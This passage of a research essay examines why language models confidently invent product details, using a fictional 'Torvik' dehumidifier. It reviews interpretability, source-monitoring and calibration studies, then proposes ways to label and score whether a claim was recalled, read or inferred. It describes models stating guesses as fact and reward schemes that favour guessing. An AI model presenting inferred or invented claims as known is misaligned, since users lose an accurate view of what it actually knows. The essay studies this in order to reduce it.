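The clearest findings are about names. In *Do I Know This Entity?*, Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2024) asked two small Gemma 2 models about basketball players, films, cities and songs. They counted a name as known if the model got at least two facts about it right and as unknown if it got them all wrong, and discarded the rest. They then used a *sparse autoencoder*, a tool that breaks a model's internal activity into *features* that each tend to respond to one thing.

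Some features were active almost only on known names and others almost only on unknown ones, across all four subjects. One responded to the real film "12 Angry Men" and another to the invented "20 Angry Men".

To test whether these features affect behaviour, Ferrando and colleagues put 100 questions about unknown names to the chat version of Gemma 2 2B. When they strengthened the unknown-name feature, the model refused almost every question. When they altered the model so it could no longer produce that feature, it refused far less often. Without any changes, the model declined to answer a question about Wilson Brown, a made-up player, but it invented an answer when they strengthened the known-name feature. The effects were weaker in Gemma 2 9B and Llama 3.1 8B.

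Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku (2024) has a similar mechanism. A group of "can't answer" features is active by default when a user asks a question, and features for familiar names suppress them. Researchers traced this by asking which sport Michael Jordan plays and asking the same about Michael Batkin, a name the model did not recognise. The model answered "basketball" for Jordan and apologised for not knowing Batkin's sport. When the researchers strengthened the "known answer" features during the Batkin question, the model named an apparently random sport. When they weakened those features during the Jordan question, its response sometimes suggested uncertainty.

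Strengthening the "unknown name" features did not make the model refuse the question about Jordan, and interventions generally had to be much larger than the model's normal activity to have an effect. So the traced mechanism is probably only part of what determines whether the model answers.

The "known answer" features help explain one error the model made without any intervention. Asked for a paper by Andrej Karpathy, a well-known AI researcher, it named a famous paper on image recognition that he did not write. Asked the same about a less famous researcher, it said that it could not name one with confidence. The features were weakly active for Karpathy, and suppressing them strongly enough made the model decline to answer. Apparently his name was familiar enough to switch off the default refusal, even though the model could not supply a correct title.

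The same could happen with a product that has a familiar name and unfamiliar internals. A model has probably learned a lot about any large appliance brand. If that brand sold an obscure dehumidifier, its name might suppress the refusal, and the model would fill in a typical defrost cycle. "Torvik" has no such associations, so a model should be more likely to respond that it has no information. This would fit HalluHard's finding that models struggled more with real but little-known titles than with invented ones. It might also explain why so many models documented the nonexistent package dotenv-vault-lite, whose name contains that of a popular real one. Nobody traced the features involved in either case, so this explanation is plausible but unconfirmed.

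A feature that responds to a name is also too coarse to label individual claims as known or inferred. The chatbot's three claims about the Torvik have different support, but they all involve the same name.

In the chat version of an earlier Gemma model, Ferrando and colleagues also found a feature that tended to be more active before wrong answers than before right ones, among questions the model did not refuse. The feature also responded to ordinary text about missing information, such as a report that the cause of a fire "remains under investigation". It separated right from wrong answers with an AUROC of 0.73, which is useful but leaves many errors undetected. It does not show whether a right answer came from memory or from a good guess.

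### Facts that a model holds but does not give

A model can have information about a product and still describe the typical design. Ruscio and Thompson (2026), in *On the Tip of the Tongue*, tested eight models with 1 to 8 billion parameters on 500 questions each, such as where a person was born. When a model did not start with the correct answer, they tried to read that answer's first token from the model's middle layers. They counted the token as readable if it scored higher than the first tokens of up to eight other answers to the same type of question.

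Depending on the model and the reading method, the correct token was readable in 23–43% of failures. A comparable method trained on random labels found it in only 10–15%, so the signal is real. But the three methods agreed on just 10–16% of failures, and it would be a mistake to treat any single figure as the share of facts that the model "really knew". (An earlier version of the paper contained an error that distorted several of its numbers.)

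A model gives each possible next token a score, and in these tests it chose the highest. Ruscio and Thompson therefore measured a margin:

margin = score of the correct token − score of its strongest rival

The model starts its answer with the wrong token when that token scores higher than the right one, even if its middle layers clearly represent the right one. Each token's score combines its average across questions with a part specific to the question. The average favoured the wrong token in 67–82% of failures, and it tended to be higher for common tokens. But removing the component linked to frequency fixed the first token in at most about 5% of failures, so the advantage of common tokens was not the main obstacle.

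When the correct token's support was raised to the level typical of successful answers, the token ranked first in 83–92% of failures, but the whole answer was then correct only 31–38% of the time. The intervention worked no better when the token had been readable beforehand, which counts against the idea that a readable answer is one the model nearly gave. It can't fix these failures in practice, because applying it requires knowing the correct answer.

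Another paper with the same main title, *On the Tip of the Tongue* (Sok, Yeom and colleagues, 2026), gave 16 open models the first token of the correct answer and let them continue. This corrected between a fifth and a half of their errors on answers longer than one token, whereas a random first token made the models less accurate.

The hint itself carries information, since anyone who has to name a Canadian city and sees "Tor" can guess the rest. Sok and colleagues therefore compared correct beginnings with wrong ones of the same type to which the model had assigned the same probability. The models continued the correct beginnings more confidently, so they seemed to recognise them, but they rarely produced them without the hint.

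A model might therefore have stored the Torvik's real defrost rule and still describe a coil sensor, because the usual design had more support when it answered. It could correctly label that answer "inferred from similar machines", but it would be wrong to say it had no information about the Torvik. But neither study examines how the model arrived at its wrong answer, so they don't show whether it could choose the right label.

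### Telling its own words from the user's

To label a claim as read in a supplied document, a model has to distinguish text it received from text it wrote. Psychologists call the human version of this ability *reality monitoring*, and its failures are associated with confabulation.

*Reality Monitoring in Large Language Models* (Ranjan, Sokratous and Odegaard, 2026) adapted a psychological test for six open models. Each model either received a pair of words and repeated the second, or received one word and made up a partner for it. It was then asked where the second word had come from.

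When asked immediately, every model identified its own words every time. Accuracy on supplied words ranged from about chance to perfect, largely because some models had failed to copy the word correctly. In a second experiment, the models went through a series of pairs before being asked about any of them. Half of the words came from each source, so guessing would give 50%.

| | Supplied words | Model's own words | Average |
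|---|---|---|---|
| No feedback | 76% | 38% | 57% |
| Told after each answer whether it was right | 57% | 57% | 57% |

Without feedback, the models tended to attribute words to the user, including words they had made up themselves. Feedback removed this tendency but left the average almost unchanged, so it seems to have shifted the models' guesses without improving their ability to tell the sources apart. Results differed widely between models, and one model began to reverse its answers when it received feedback. After the delay, the models' confidence was almost unrelated to whether they were right.

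For a support chatbot, attributing its own words to the user is the more harmful error. Suppose an owner pasted in the Torvik's manual, and the chatbot guessed a ten-minute delay early in a long conversation. It might later cite the manual for that delay. Ordinary software can search the manual for the claim, so labelling the claim's source doesn't have to depend on the model's own judgement.

There is no such check for recall and inference. The poor results on word pairs are discouraging, because a model has access to the conversation while it answers but not to its training text. But they are only indirect evidence, since a model might represent the origin of a fact quite differently from the origin of a word in a conversation.

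### Recall and inference compared directly

*Fact Recall, Heuristics or Pure Guesswork?* (Saynova, Hagström and colleagues, 2024) comes closest to separating recall from inference, as a source label must. A model that completes "Astrid Lindgren was born in" with "Sweden" may have learned where the author was born, or it may be inferring the answer from her Swedish-sounding name. Earlier research had often treated every correct completion as recall. Saynova and colleagues examined 1,209 completions from one widely used set and found 510 that probably relied on such shortcuts.

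Researchers built separate sets of examples for GPT-2 XL and two Llama 2 models. The recall set contained correct, consistent answers about well-known subjects, with no sign that the model had used a shortcut. The shortcut set contained consistent answers about invented subjects, which the model could not have memorised. A third set contained guesses that changed with the wording of the question, and a fourth contained ordinary text that did not state a fact. The shortcut set is the most similar to made-up explanations of how a product works, because the model answers confidently from what is typical.

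The researchers then used *causal tracing*, which scrambles the model's internal representation of the subject and restores one piece at a time to see which pieces bring the answer back. For recalled facts, the important pieces were in the middle layers, at the last token of the subject's name, but for shortcuts no single position was decisive. A small classifier trained on these patterns sorted examples into the four sets with 72–78% accuracy, compared with 25% by chance.

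This is the best evidence that recall and inference can look different inside a model, but it has a serious weakness. The shortcut examples were about invented subjects and the recall examples were about popular ones, so the classifier may have partly detected whether the name was familiar. A better test would take one real product and compare claims the model recalls about it with claims it infers.

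In *Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?*, Cheang, Chan and colleagues (2025) reached a more pessimistic conclusion by comparing wrong answers with correct ones. They asked Llama 3 8B and a Mistral model 12,293 factual questions. For each wrong answer, they prevented the model from using the subject's name and measured how much its predictions changed. A large change meant the answer depended on something the model had learned to associate with that subject. For example, a model may state that Barack Obama was born in Chicago because the two names often occur together.

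Inside the model, these *associated* errors looked much like correct recall. In Llama, five detection methods separated them from correct answers with an AUROC of only 0.48–0.69, compared with 0.86–0.93 for *unassociated* errors, which did not depend on the subject. Cheang and colleagues also trained Llama to refuse questions that had led to one type of error. It then refused 82% of new questions of that type when the errors were unassociated, but only 33% when they were associated.

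Associated errors made up 1% of answers about the least popular subjects and 14% of answers about the most popular. If products follow the same pattern, a guess about the Torvik should be fairly easy to detect, because the name doesn't influence it. A wrong claim about a famous brand's machine would be harder to detect if the model based it on the brand's other machines.

But a question about a product usually also says what kind of product it is, and the model strongly and correctly associates the word "dehumidifier" with coil sensors. When it says the Torvik has a coil sensor, it is in one sense recalling how dehumidifiers usually work. A detector that reported "recall" would be right about the general fact but would still mislead the owner about the Torvik.

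Researchers have not settled whether models use separate mechanisms for recall and reasoning, as *Disentangling Recall and Reasoning in Transformer Models* (2025) points out. *Beyond Fixed Directions* (2026) accepts earlier evidence that one direction in a model's internal activity separates questions that call for reasoning from questions that call for facts, but asks whether this direction survives further training. Even if it does, separating two kinds of question is different from identifying which sentences in a single answer are recalled and which are inferred.

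A single claim can also have more than one source. When Claude 3.5 Haiku answered "basketball", support came partly from features specific to Michael Jordan and partly from features that would promote any sport. In a medical example, the model's features for preeclampsia, a complication of pregnancy, became active even though the question listed only symptoms and test results. When researchers suppressed these features, the model suggested asking about a different symptom. So an inference sometimes includes an intermediate step that researchers can find. But if a claim about a coil sensor rested partly on a half-remembered product page and partly on what the model had learned about other dehumidifiers, neither "recalled" nor "inferred" would describe it entirely accurately.

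### How well a model can detect its errors

A model that can't reliably report where a claim came from may also have difficulty identifying which claims are likely to be wrong. Yona and colleagues argue that even well-calibrated models have trouble separating their correct claims from their wrong ones, a shortfall they call the *discrimination gap*.

The AUROC range of 0.70 to 0.85 comes from several studies. Farquhar and colleagues' method, which compares the meanings of repeated answers, averaged 0.79 over 30 combinations of model and task. GPT-4o-mini scored lower, at 0.68–0.72, on facts in biographies, but those facts may be a closer match for facts about little-known products.

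At the AUROC of 0.71 in one paper's simulation, a chatbot that made 1,000 claims, 750 of them true, would have to leave out 390 of the true ones (52%) to cut its error rate to 5%. At an AUROC of 0.85, the loss of true claims would still be about 28%, and that loss would fall below 5% only at 0.95 or above. A developer who wants a helpful chatbot will probably not accept such losses, and most leading models rarely declined to answer in the test the paper examined.

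They conjecture that the gap may be fundamental, because a model may not contain the information needed to separate all its errors from its correct answers. As evidence, they note that detectors trained to read truth from a model's internal activity often do badly on new kinds of questions. They also point to a study in which training models to confess to misbehaviour did not carry over to hallucinations. Better detectors might still find this information. Ruscio and Thompson's readable answers give that possibility some support, although reading them required knowing which token to look for.

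### Testing faithful uncertainty

Yona and colleagues propose faithful uncertainty, which doesn't require a model to detect whether its answer is true. If a model says the Torvik waits ten minutes, whether that is true depends on the machine, but whether the model would give a different number if asked again depends only on the model. In principle, the model therefore already contains everything it needs to report its uncertainty.

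The proposal also preserves useful answers. If a well-calibrated model has 60% confidence in each of 100 claims, abstaining would lose about 60 true claims to avoid about 40 false ones. Hedging keeps all 100 and warns the user that each may be wrong.

Yona and colleagues regard this as a form of *metacognition*, the ability to monitor and regulate one's own thinking. Liu, Gani and colleagues (2026) survey the research in *Metacognition in LLMs* and find no agreed definition for language models and no agreement on how far models have the ability. Yona and colleagues warn that a model might learn to hedge whenever a rare name appears, without drawing on its internal state. Such a model would sound suitably cautious about the Torvik, but its hedges would not distinguish the sensor from the ten-minute delay.

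They also acknowledge that some errors, which they call "honest mistakes", would remain. These are false claims that the model is highly confident in, and only better knowledge would fix them. A large share of made-up mechanisms could be errors of this kind.

Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025) studied errors of this type in *Too Consistent to Detect*. They asked each question once in the usual way and 15 more times with some randomness, and called an error consistent if all 16 answers meant the same thing. As models got larger, inconsistent errors became much rarer, but consistent errors stayed about as frequent or increased slightly. The table shows how well different signals separated each type of error from correct answers, as AUROC ranges across four models and two question sets. The last two rows are for detectors trained on one set and tested on the other.

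| Signal | Errors that vary | Consistent errors |
|---|---|---|
| Disagreement between repeated answers | 0.82–0.92 | 0.36–0.54 |
| Probability of the answer's words | 0.65–0.86 | 0.46–0.63 |
| The model's own verdict on its answer | 0.67–0.85 | 0.53–0.75 |
| The model's internal activity | 0.86–0.92 | 0.69–0.79 |
| Internal activity of that model and a second one | 0.89–0.95 | 0.79–0.88 |

The result in the first row is partly true by definition. Tan and colleagues selected the consistent errors because the answers agreed, so disagreement could hardly reveal them. The other rows are more informative because they show that consistent errors are also harder to detect from the model's word probabilities, its assessment of its own answers and its internal activity, although the internal activity still contains a fair amount of information.

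A model could easily make a consistent error about a typical mechanism. If it is trained to give the most likely answer, it may say every time that the Torvik has a sensor. Its answer for the delay is more likely to vary, perhaps between ten and fifteen minutes. Under faithful uncertainty, the model would then hedge the delay but state the sensor as fact.

For most owners, that would be much better than the original answer, but the owner of an unusual machine would still get a false statement with no warning.

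Using a second model helped in Tan and colleagues' tests, partly because different models seldom made the same consistent errors. Llama 3.1 70B consistently made the same error on only 9.6% of the questions that Qwen 2.5 14B consistently got wrong. The overlap is probably greater for questions about how a product or system works, judging by the package names that all the models in Churilov's tests invented.

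Changing the product's name might reveal more than repeating the question. A developer could ask the model how the Torvik defrosts, then ask the same about several dehumidifiers with invented names. If the model described a coil sensor and a ten-minute delay for all of them, the name "Torvik" probably contributed nothing to the answer, and "inferred from similar machines" would be a fair label. Cheang and colleagues used the same logic when they prevented the model from using the subject's name, but this test doesn't require access to the model's internals.

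The method would make mistakes in both directions. If the model had learned the Torvik's real rule and that rule happened to be typical, the answers would match and the label would wrongly say "inferred". This would do little harm, because the owner would only be checking a true claim. A different answer for the real product would be harder to interpret, because the model could have learned something about that machine or could just have associated the brand's name with a different one, much as it associates Obama's name with Chicago.

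## What a label on a claim should say and how to score it

Even if a model could detect which of its claims about the Torvik it had inferred, it would need a way to mark them in its answer, and its developer would need a way to check that the marks were correct.

### A number, a hedge or a source

A chatbot could attach a confidence number to each claim, hedge in ordinary words, or name the source. The table shows all three for the answer about the Torvik, with illustrative confidence levels.

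| Claim | Confidence number | Hedge | Source label |
|---|---|---|---|
| The coil can ice over in a cool room | 95% | (none) | Recalled about dehumidifiers in general |
| A sensor on the coil detects the ice | 80% | "probably" | Inferred from similar machines |
| The delay is ten minutes | 10% | "possibly" | Guessed |

Numbers are the easiest to score, because every claim is either true or false. But the owner can't tell from a number why the model is unsure. Suppose the chatbot also claims, with 80% confidence, that the water tank holds four litres, and that it learned this from a shop listing. The owner then mentions that the Torvik is a desiccant model, which absorbs moisture with a drying material and has no cold coil. The claim about the sensor loses its basis, as does everything else the chatbot inferred from the usual design, but the claim about the tank is unaffected. Source labels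 would show which claims to withdraw, which the numbers can't do because both claims had 80%.

"Probably" has the same weakness, since it can signal either a hazy memory or a sound inference. A longer hedge can tell the reader which it is, as in "Most of these machines have a sensor on the coil, so this one probably does." The label also has to be near the claim. In the responses that Dasu and colleagues counted as hedged compliance, a warning came before a page of invented code, and a reader could not tell which lines it covered.

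A label that gives only a claim's source doesn't show how certain the claim is, because a model can infer one thing with near certainty and another with little better than even odds. The best label probably gives the source and, where it isn't obvious, a rough level of confidence. Linguists already treat source and certainty as separate. Du, Kümpel and colleagues (2026), in *It's Not What You Say, It's How You Say It*, classify statements by their evidence ("According to the World Factbook") and independently by their certainty ("might be").

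Their experiment also suggests that a wrong source label can do harm. They gave 18 open models false statements, such as that London is the capital of France, and then asked two yes-or-no questions to see whether the model had accepted them. Attributing a falsehood to an authority was among the more persuasive ways to present it, while "My brother believes" and "might be" were among the less persuasive. If one agent labelled a guess about the Torvik as "read in the manual", another agent that used its notes might be more likely to accept the guess. (The models were also unusually easy to persuade in a tone meant for small children, so they were evidently not just weighing the evidence.)

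### Languages that mark the source

Many languages have *evidentials*, grammatical markers that show whether a speaker witnessed something, inferred it or heard it from someone else. Kwon (2026), in *Explicit, Not Longer*, points out that in a large class of languages a speaker cannot make a statement without one. This requirement is the main thing evidentials add to the design of labels. If every claim needs a source label, a missing label is an obvious fault. English speakers can leave the source out, so a flat statement could mean that the speaker knows or merely that the speaker didn't specify.

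Turkish has two past-tense endings that work roughly this way. *Benchmarking Source-Sensitive Reasoning in Turkish* (Karakaş and Şimşek, 2026) gives the example "Ahmet saw Ali". On the traditional account, the ending -DI implies that the speaker witnessed this, and -mIş implies that the speaker inferred it or heard about it. (The capitals stand for sounds that vary from word to word.) A chatbot would need a finer distinction, because -mIş would cover both a claim from the manual and an inference from other machines. Linguists disagree about whether -DI encodes direct evidence or only tends to suggest it.

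Karakaş and Şimşek asked 75 native speakers to supply the missing last word of sentences such as "According to the municipality's SMS alert, the water ..." and "According to the lady next door, the water ...". Both sentences report second-hand information, so if the ending marked only the type of source, it would not differ between them. But among answers with one of the two endings, 68% had -DI after a trustworthy source and 52% after a less trustworthy one. The speakers apparently used the ending partly to show how strongly they committed to the claim.

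Source labels could drift in the same way. A model might learn to write "recalled" whenever it is confident and "inferred" whenever it isn't, so that the label only reports confidence. To detect this, a test needs to include inferences the model is confident about and memories it is unsure of, as well as the easier cases.

The researchers also gave 200 such sentences to ten language models, most of them small and several tuned for Turkish. When the models were simply asked for the missing word, their share of usable answers ranged from 0% to 64.5%. Gemma 3 27B shifted in the same direction as the people, using -DI in 98.5% of usable answers after trustworthy sources and 88.9% after the others. Orbita shifted the other way, using it in 67.5% after trustworthy sources and 81.5% after the others. When the models had to choose between the two endings, several shifted in the human direction, but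 none of the shifts was statistically significant after correcting for the number of models tested.

Karakaş and Şimşek conclude that there is a clear gap between people and models. The unstable results across prompts support this, but the forced-choice results are weaker evidence for it than they seem. A Turkish version of Gemma 2 9B chose -DI 60% of the time after trustworthy sources and 44% after the others, the same 16-point shift as in people's answers. Its accuracy was only 58%, counting -DI as right after a trustworthy source and -mIş after the others, but people's answers would also score 58% by that rule. With 200 sentences per model, the test could easily fail to confirm a shift of this size. The comparison is also loose because people wrote their own words instead of choosing between two options.

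The sentences also stated the source openly. A model that labels its own claims has to work out the source without such a cue. Psychologists call this *source monitoring* when people do it. In the usual account, people judge where a memory came from by its qualities, such as how much visual detail it has, rather than by retrieving a tag stored with it. This means a person can remember a fact correctly and be wrong about where they learned it. Tests of source monitoring therefore score the source separately from the content, and they include items from every source. The experiment by Ranjan and colleagues, in which models had to tell their own words from the user's, shows why every source should be included. The models mostly tended to credit the user, so a test with only the user's words would have made them look fairly good.

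### What developers ask of their models

Anthropic's *Claude’s Constitution* (2026) describes how the company's model Claude should behave. One of its honesty standards is being "calibrated". Claude should acknowledge its uncertainty or lack of knowledge when relevant, and avoid conveying beliefs "with more or less confidence than it actually has".

A flat statement of the ten-minute delay would break this rule if the model had little confidence in the number. The sensor is a harder case because, if the model were almost certain that the Torvik had one, a flat statement would convey the right confidence even though the model had learned nothing about the Torvik. "Lack of knowledge" could reasonably cover this. Anthropic also rules out false impressions from "misleading implicature", and an exact setting implies that someone looked it up. But that rule concerns impressions that Claude tries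 to create, and a confabulated mechanism involves no such attempt. So the constitution covers confidence explicitly and the source of a claim mostly by implication.

OpenAI publishes a longer document, the Model Spec, with examples of good and bad replies. In the October 2025 version, OpenAI (2025) told models to express uncertainty whenever it would or should affect what the user does, and more strongly when an error would be costly. Models were to use natural phrases such as "I think" and to avoid percentages unless someone asked for them. OpenAI also ranked the possible outcomes:

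confident right answer > hedged right answer > no answer > hedged wrong answer > confident wrong answer

The ranking does not account for where a claim came from. If the Torvik does have a sensor, stating this flatly ranks above marking it as an inference, even though the model only assumed the machine was typical and happened to be right. OpenAI added that models should not treat the ranking as a reason to avoid expressing uncertainty.

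Some of the examples came closer to source labels. One concerned MD5 hashes, strings of characters that a program computes from a text. The hash of "hello" appears all over the web. In one approved reply, the model gave this hash, said it was working from memory, and noted that the hash is common in programming tutorials. Prefacing the hash with just "If I remember correctly" counted as a minor fault. A model is unlikely to have memorised the hash of "gremlin", and in the approved reply it admitted uncertainty and recommended a tool. But nobody can infer a hash from similar hashes, so the example is like the ten-minute delay and has no equivalent of the sensor.

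In another example, which is closer to a question about a mechanism, a user asks why one company wants to buy another. The approved reply separates the reasons that reports suggest from other possible reasons, and adds that neither company has confirmed anything. OpenAI marked two other replies as violations, one that gave an explanation without qualification and one that only called the whole subject speculation. In a similar reply about the Torvik, the model would explain that most dehumidifiers have a sensor on the coil and that this one may too, but that it has no documentation for the Torvik.

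OpenAI's advice on numbers would help less. It recommended round figures and words like "about" for uncertain quantities. An answer of "about ten minutes" follows this advice, but the owner still wouldn't know from it that the figure came from other machines.

OpenAI has since changed the document. An August 2026 update clarified how models should handle false or unsupported premises and added a section called "Be clear about capabilities and limits", according to OpenAI's *Model Release Notes*. On October 29, 2026, the company reorganised the guidance around five values, as it announced in *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*. One is honesty and transparency, which Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) summarises as being truthful about what the model knows, does and is uncertain about. "What the model knows" is arguably closer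 to a source label than confidence is. The company also retired much of its detailed style guidance, so the 2025 examples may no longer match the current wording. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, judged the new version similar to the old one in philosophy and practice.

These documents describe what the companies want, and models follow them imperfectly. Guo and Wolfe (2026), in *Introducing Model Spec Evals*, tested OpenAI's models with 596 prompts and had GPT-5 Thinking grade the replies. Compliance was 72% for GPT-4o, 89% for GPT-5 Thinking and 87% for the later GPT-5.4 Thinking. The prompts cover 225 points, with an average of fewer than three prompts per point, so the overall figure is weak evidence of how well models express uncertainty.

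### Why "recalled" is hard to verify

The label "read in the manual" is easy to check by searching the manual. The label "recalled" is correct only if the training text contained the claim and the model made the claim because of that text. Developers seldom publish their training text, and even a complete copy would show only whether it contained the claim. A model could have trained on the Torvik's manual, lost the details, and inferred that the Torvik has a coil sensor because other machines do. "Recalled" would then be the wrong label, even though the claim is true and the manual was in the training text.

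Researchers can still learn something by searching a public training corpus. Kandpal and colleagues counted the documents relevant to each question, and Jung and Gonen searched the Dolma collection to make sure their invented names were absent. A search is better at ruling out recall than at confirming it. If no document describes the Torvik's defrost cycle, the model can't have recalled it. But the search has to be thorough, since the manual might give the delay as 600 seconds, or the same machine might appear under another brand's name.

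Asking the same question repeatedly requires no access to the training text. Tan and colleagues did this, and Saynova and colleagues similarly treated answers that changed with the wording as guesses. Changing answers are reasonable evidence for the label "guessed", although a model can also recall a fact under one wording and miss it under another. Consistent answers don't distinguish "recalled" from "inferred", because a model may infer a coil sensor every time. Repeated answers are a better standard for faithful uncertainty, which concerns only how settled the model's answer is.

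The most direct solution is to control what the model learns. Miao and Kearns did a simple version of this by training small models on chosen samples of facts about films, so they knew which facts each model had seen. In a version for source labels, which is only a proposal, researchers would write manuals for several dozen fictional dehumidifiers, leave out selected facts, and *fine-tune* an open model on the manuals (train it further on this small set of text). They would then ask the model about the facts they had taught it and the ones they had left out.

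All the product names would appear in the training text, so an unfamiliar name could not reveal which claims were inferred. It might have done so in Saynova and colleagues' comparison.

A fact that was "taught" was not necessarily "recalled". To check, the researchers could train a second copy of the model on manuals that omit a given fact. If the copy trained on the full manual gave a delay of 15 minutes on 90% of tries and the other copy did so on 10%, the manual would account for most of those answers. If both copies named a coil sensor every time, the manual might have contributed nothing. This method is limited because a model may store a fact from a few days of fine-tuning differently from one it learned during pretraining.

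### Typical and atypical products in pairs

The proposed test would be much more informative if the fictional products came in pairs. The two machines in each pair would be alike, except that one would have the usual design, such as a sensor on the coil, and the other an unusual one, such as defrosting according to the room's temperature. The table shows what the researchers could conclude from the model's answer.

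| | The manual covers defrosting | The manual leaves it out |
|---|---|---|
| **Typical machine** | "Coil sensor" is right, but the model may have recalled or inferred it | "Coil sensor" is right, and the model inferred it |
| **Atypical machine** | "Room temperature" is good evidence of recall, and "coil sensor" suggests that the usual design overrode the manual | "Coil sensor" is wrong, and the model inferred it |

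With typical machines alone, a model that ignored every manual would get the right answer each time. The atypical machines expose this.

The cells on the right show why the researchers should grade source separately from truth. When the manual leaves out defrosting, the model cannot tell the two machines apart, so it should write "inferred" for both. An accuracy test would reward one answer and penalise the other, but a source-label test would give both the same credit. The researchers should also swap the manuals between copies of the model, so that only one copy is given the fact about each machine. Otherwise a difference between labels might come from the names or the wording.

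### Scoring the labels

Suppose that a model makes ten claims about one of these fictional machines. Its training text stated five of them and left out the other five. The model marks four claims as inferred, three of them correctly, and states the rest as known. (To keep the example simple, it treats every taught claim as recalled and does not separate inferences from guesses.)

| | Marked as inferred | Stated as known | Total |
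|---|---|---|---|
| **Untaught** | 3 | 2 | 5 |
| **Taught** | 1 | 4 | 5 |

*Precision* is the share of marked claims that are untaught, and *recall* is the share of untaught claims that the model marked. "Recall" is a technical term here and doesn't refer to remembering.

precision = 3 / (3 + 1) = 75%

recall = 3 / (3 + 2) = 60%

untaught claims that pass as known = 2 / 5 = 40%

taught claims wrongly marked = 1 / 5 = 20%

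The 40% matters most to the owner, because those claims look as dependable as the ones from the manual.

A model could get 100% recall by marking all ten claims as inferred, but its precision would be 50% and its labels would be useless. The usual way to combine the two measures is the F1 score, 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall). It doesn't distinguish this model from the first one, because both score 0.67. A better summary is *balanced accuracy*, the average of the share of untaught claims marked and the share of taught claims left unmarked. The first model gets (60% + 80%) / 2 = 70%, and the one that marks everything gets (100% + 0%) / 2 = 50%, which is no better than chance.

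Precision also depends on the mix of claims. If the same model with the same error rates made 50 taught claims and 5 untaught ones, it would mark 10 taught claims and 3 untaught ones, for a precision of 23%. With 5 taught claims and 50 untaught ones, its precision would be 97%. A developer therefore can't compare precision between a test on famous products and a test on obscure ones.

A model could also improve its score by saying less. If it dropped the two untaught claims that it had failed to mark, its recall would rise to 100%. Dropping them would make the answer better if they were arbitrary numbers, but worse if they were useful inferences. The test should also report how many true claims the answer contained.

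### What calibration scores leave out

Researchers usually score confidence with the *Brier score* or the *expected calibration error*. The Brier score is the average squared difference between the confidence in a claim and the outcome, which is 1 for a true claim and 0 for a false one:

Brier score = average of (confidence − outcome)²

For the expected calibration error, researchers sort the claims into groups with similar confidence and compare each group's average confidence with the share that proved true:

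expected calibration error = sum over groups of (share of all claims in the group) × |average confidence − share true|

Zero is the best score for both expected calibration error and the Brier score. Of the two perfectly calibrated models described earlier, one gives every claim 60% confidence and the other gives each claim either 90% or 30%. Both have an expected calibration error of 0, but the first has a Brier score of 0.24 and the second has 0.15, because the Brier score also improves when a model separates true claims from false ones.

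Neither the Brier score nor the expected calibration error depends on a claim's source. Suppose eight of the ten claims about the fictional dehumidifier are true and the model gives all ten 80% confidence. The Brier score is 0.16 and the expected calibration error is 0. Both scores would be the same whether the model marked only the five untaught claims as inferred, getting every label right, or only the five taught ones, getting every label wrong.

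A developer therefore needs both kinds of score. Publishing the share of true claims under each label would also help. If 85% of a model's "inferred" claims about appliances were true and only 15% of its "guessed" ones, an owner would have a much better idea of how far to trust each label. These shares need to be measured on real products, because researchers who invent a dehumidifier also decide how typical it is.

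### Whether labels survive compression

An agent that works for a long time stores notes for later use, and software often shortens them to save space, which tends to remove qualifications. In earlier work that Kwon summarises, 55% of stored notes based on conversational hearsay no longer showed how well founded the claim was, compared with 7% of those based on business email.

In August 2026, Kwon tested whether a label's format affects how often a claim's qualification survives compression. Each of 60 claims appeared in two notes with the same content. One note put the source and certainty in brackets after the claim, and the other put them on separate lines that began with SOURCE and CERTAINTY. A model then compressed each note, together with seven unrelated ones, into a total of 25 or 12 words. Another model call, without access to the original, judged whether the result stated the claim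 as fact, qualified it, or left it out. The table gives the share of notes that kept the qualification.

| | Claude Haiku 4.5 | Claude Sonnet 4.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Labelled lines | 30% | 56% |
| Brackets | 14% | 41% |

The difference was about 15 points for both models. Kwon then wrote 60 new claims, published a prediction in advance, and found a difference of 15.6 points on Haiku.

At the 25-word limit, Haiku dropped about half of both the labelled and the bracketed claims. Of the claims it kept, it stated 20% of the labelled ones as bare facts, compared with 57% of the bracketed ones. For the Torvik, "has a coil sensor (inferred from similar machines)" would be more likely to become "has a coil sensor" than the same note with its source on a separate line.

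Kwon tried several intermediate forms to find out why. Making the bracketed note longer with irrelevant text didn't help. Adding labels to separate lines helped on both models, by 10 and 13 points, but Kwon could not confirm this with a simpler scoring program that didn't recognise the labels. Full sentences such as "This came from Y" did about as well as labelled lines, but the margin of error was too wide to call them equal.

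The figures are consistent, but the evidence is narrow. Kwon wrote all the claims, both models and the judge came from Anthropic, and the limits were severe. With more room, the form made little difference. An earlier set of ten claims, all about office work, showed an advantage of only 3.7 points. The notes also recorded how reliable an outside source was, not whether a model had inferred something itself, so the result may not apply exactly to source labels.

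Labelled lines did worst when sources disagreed. In one note, the sales team placed a client relationship in Helsinki while the account plan placed it in Berlin, and a single SOURCE line had to hold both. Notes about products would often have this problem, for example when a manual and a repair forum give different defrost delays. A format that allows several sources might fix it, but Kwon has not tested one.

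Separate lines also let ordinary software check that every stored claim has a source, without interpreting hedges. If the original named a speaker and the SOURCE line is empty, the program can reject the note. But it can't detect when a model has labeled an inference "recalled".

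## Training models to label their claims

Developers first tried to teach models to admit ignorance by fine-tuning them on examples. In R-Tuning, a method from 2024, researchers ask a model questions with known answers, note which ones it gets wrong, and train it to express doubt about those. *Beyond Binary Rewards* (Damani, Puri and colleagues, 2025) describes an earlier experiment, from 2022, in which researchers fine-tuned GPT-3 to state its confidence in an answer, using its measured accuracy as the target.

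Such examples are right for only one model at one time. If a developer later added the Torvik's manual to the training text, examples that taught the model to say "I don't know" about the Torvik would be out of date. The training also works better on some questions than others. When Cheang and colleagues trained a model to refuse questions it had got wrong, it rarely learned to refuse those where a familiar name had caused the error.

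*Reinforcement learning* needs no example answers. The model tries several answers to each question, a program scores them, and training makes the high-scoring ones more likely. If a right answer scores 1 and anything else scores 0, a wrong guess scores the same as "I don't know", so the model does better by guessing, as it does on most benchmarks. Confidence also tends to rise. In *Decoupling Reasoning and Confidence*, Ma, Wen and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-8B this way on mathematics. Its average confidence rose from about 0.88 to above 0.98, and it became more overconfident.

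### Rewarding accuracy and honest confidence together

Damani and colleagues had the model state its confidence with each answer and changed the reward to:

reward = correctness − (confidence − correctness)²

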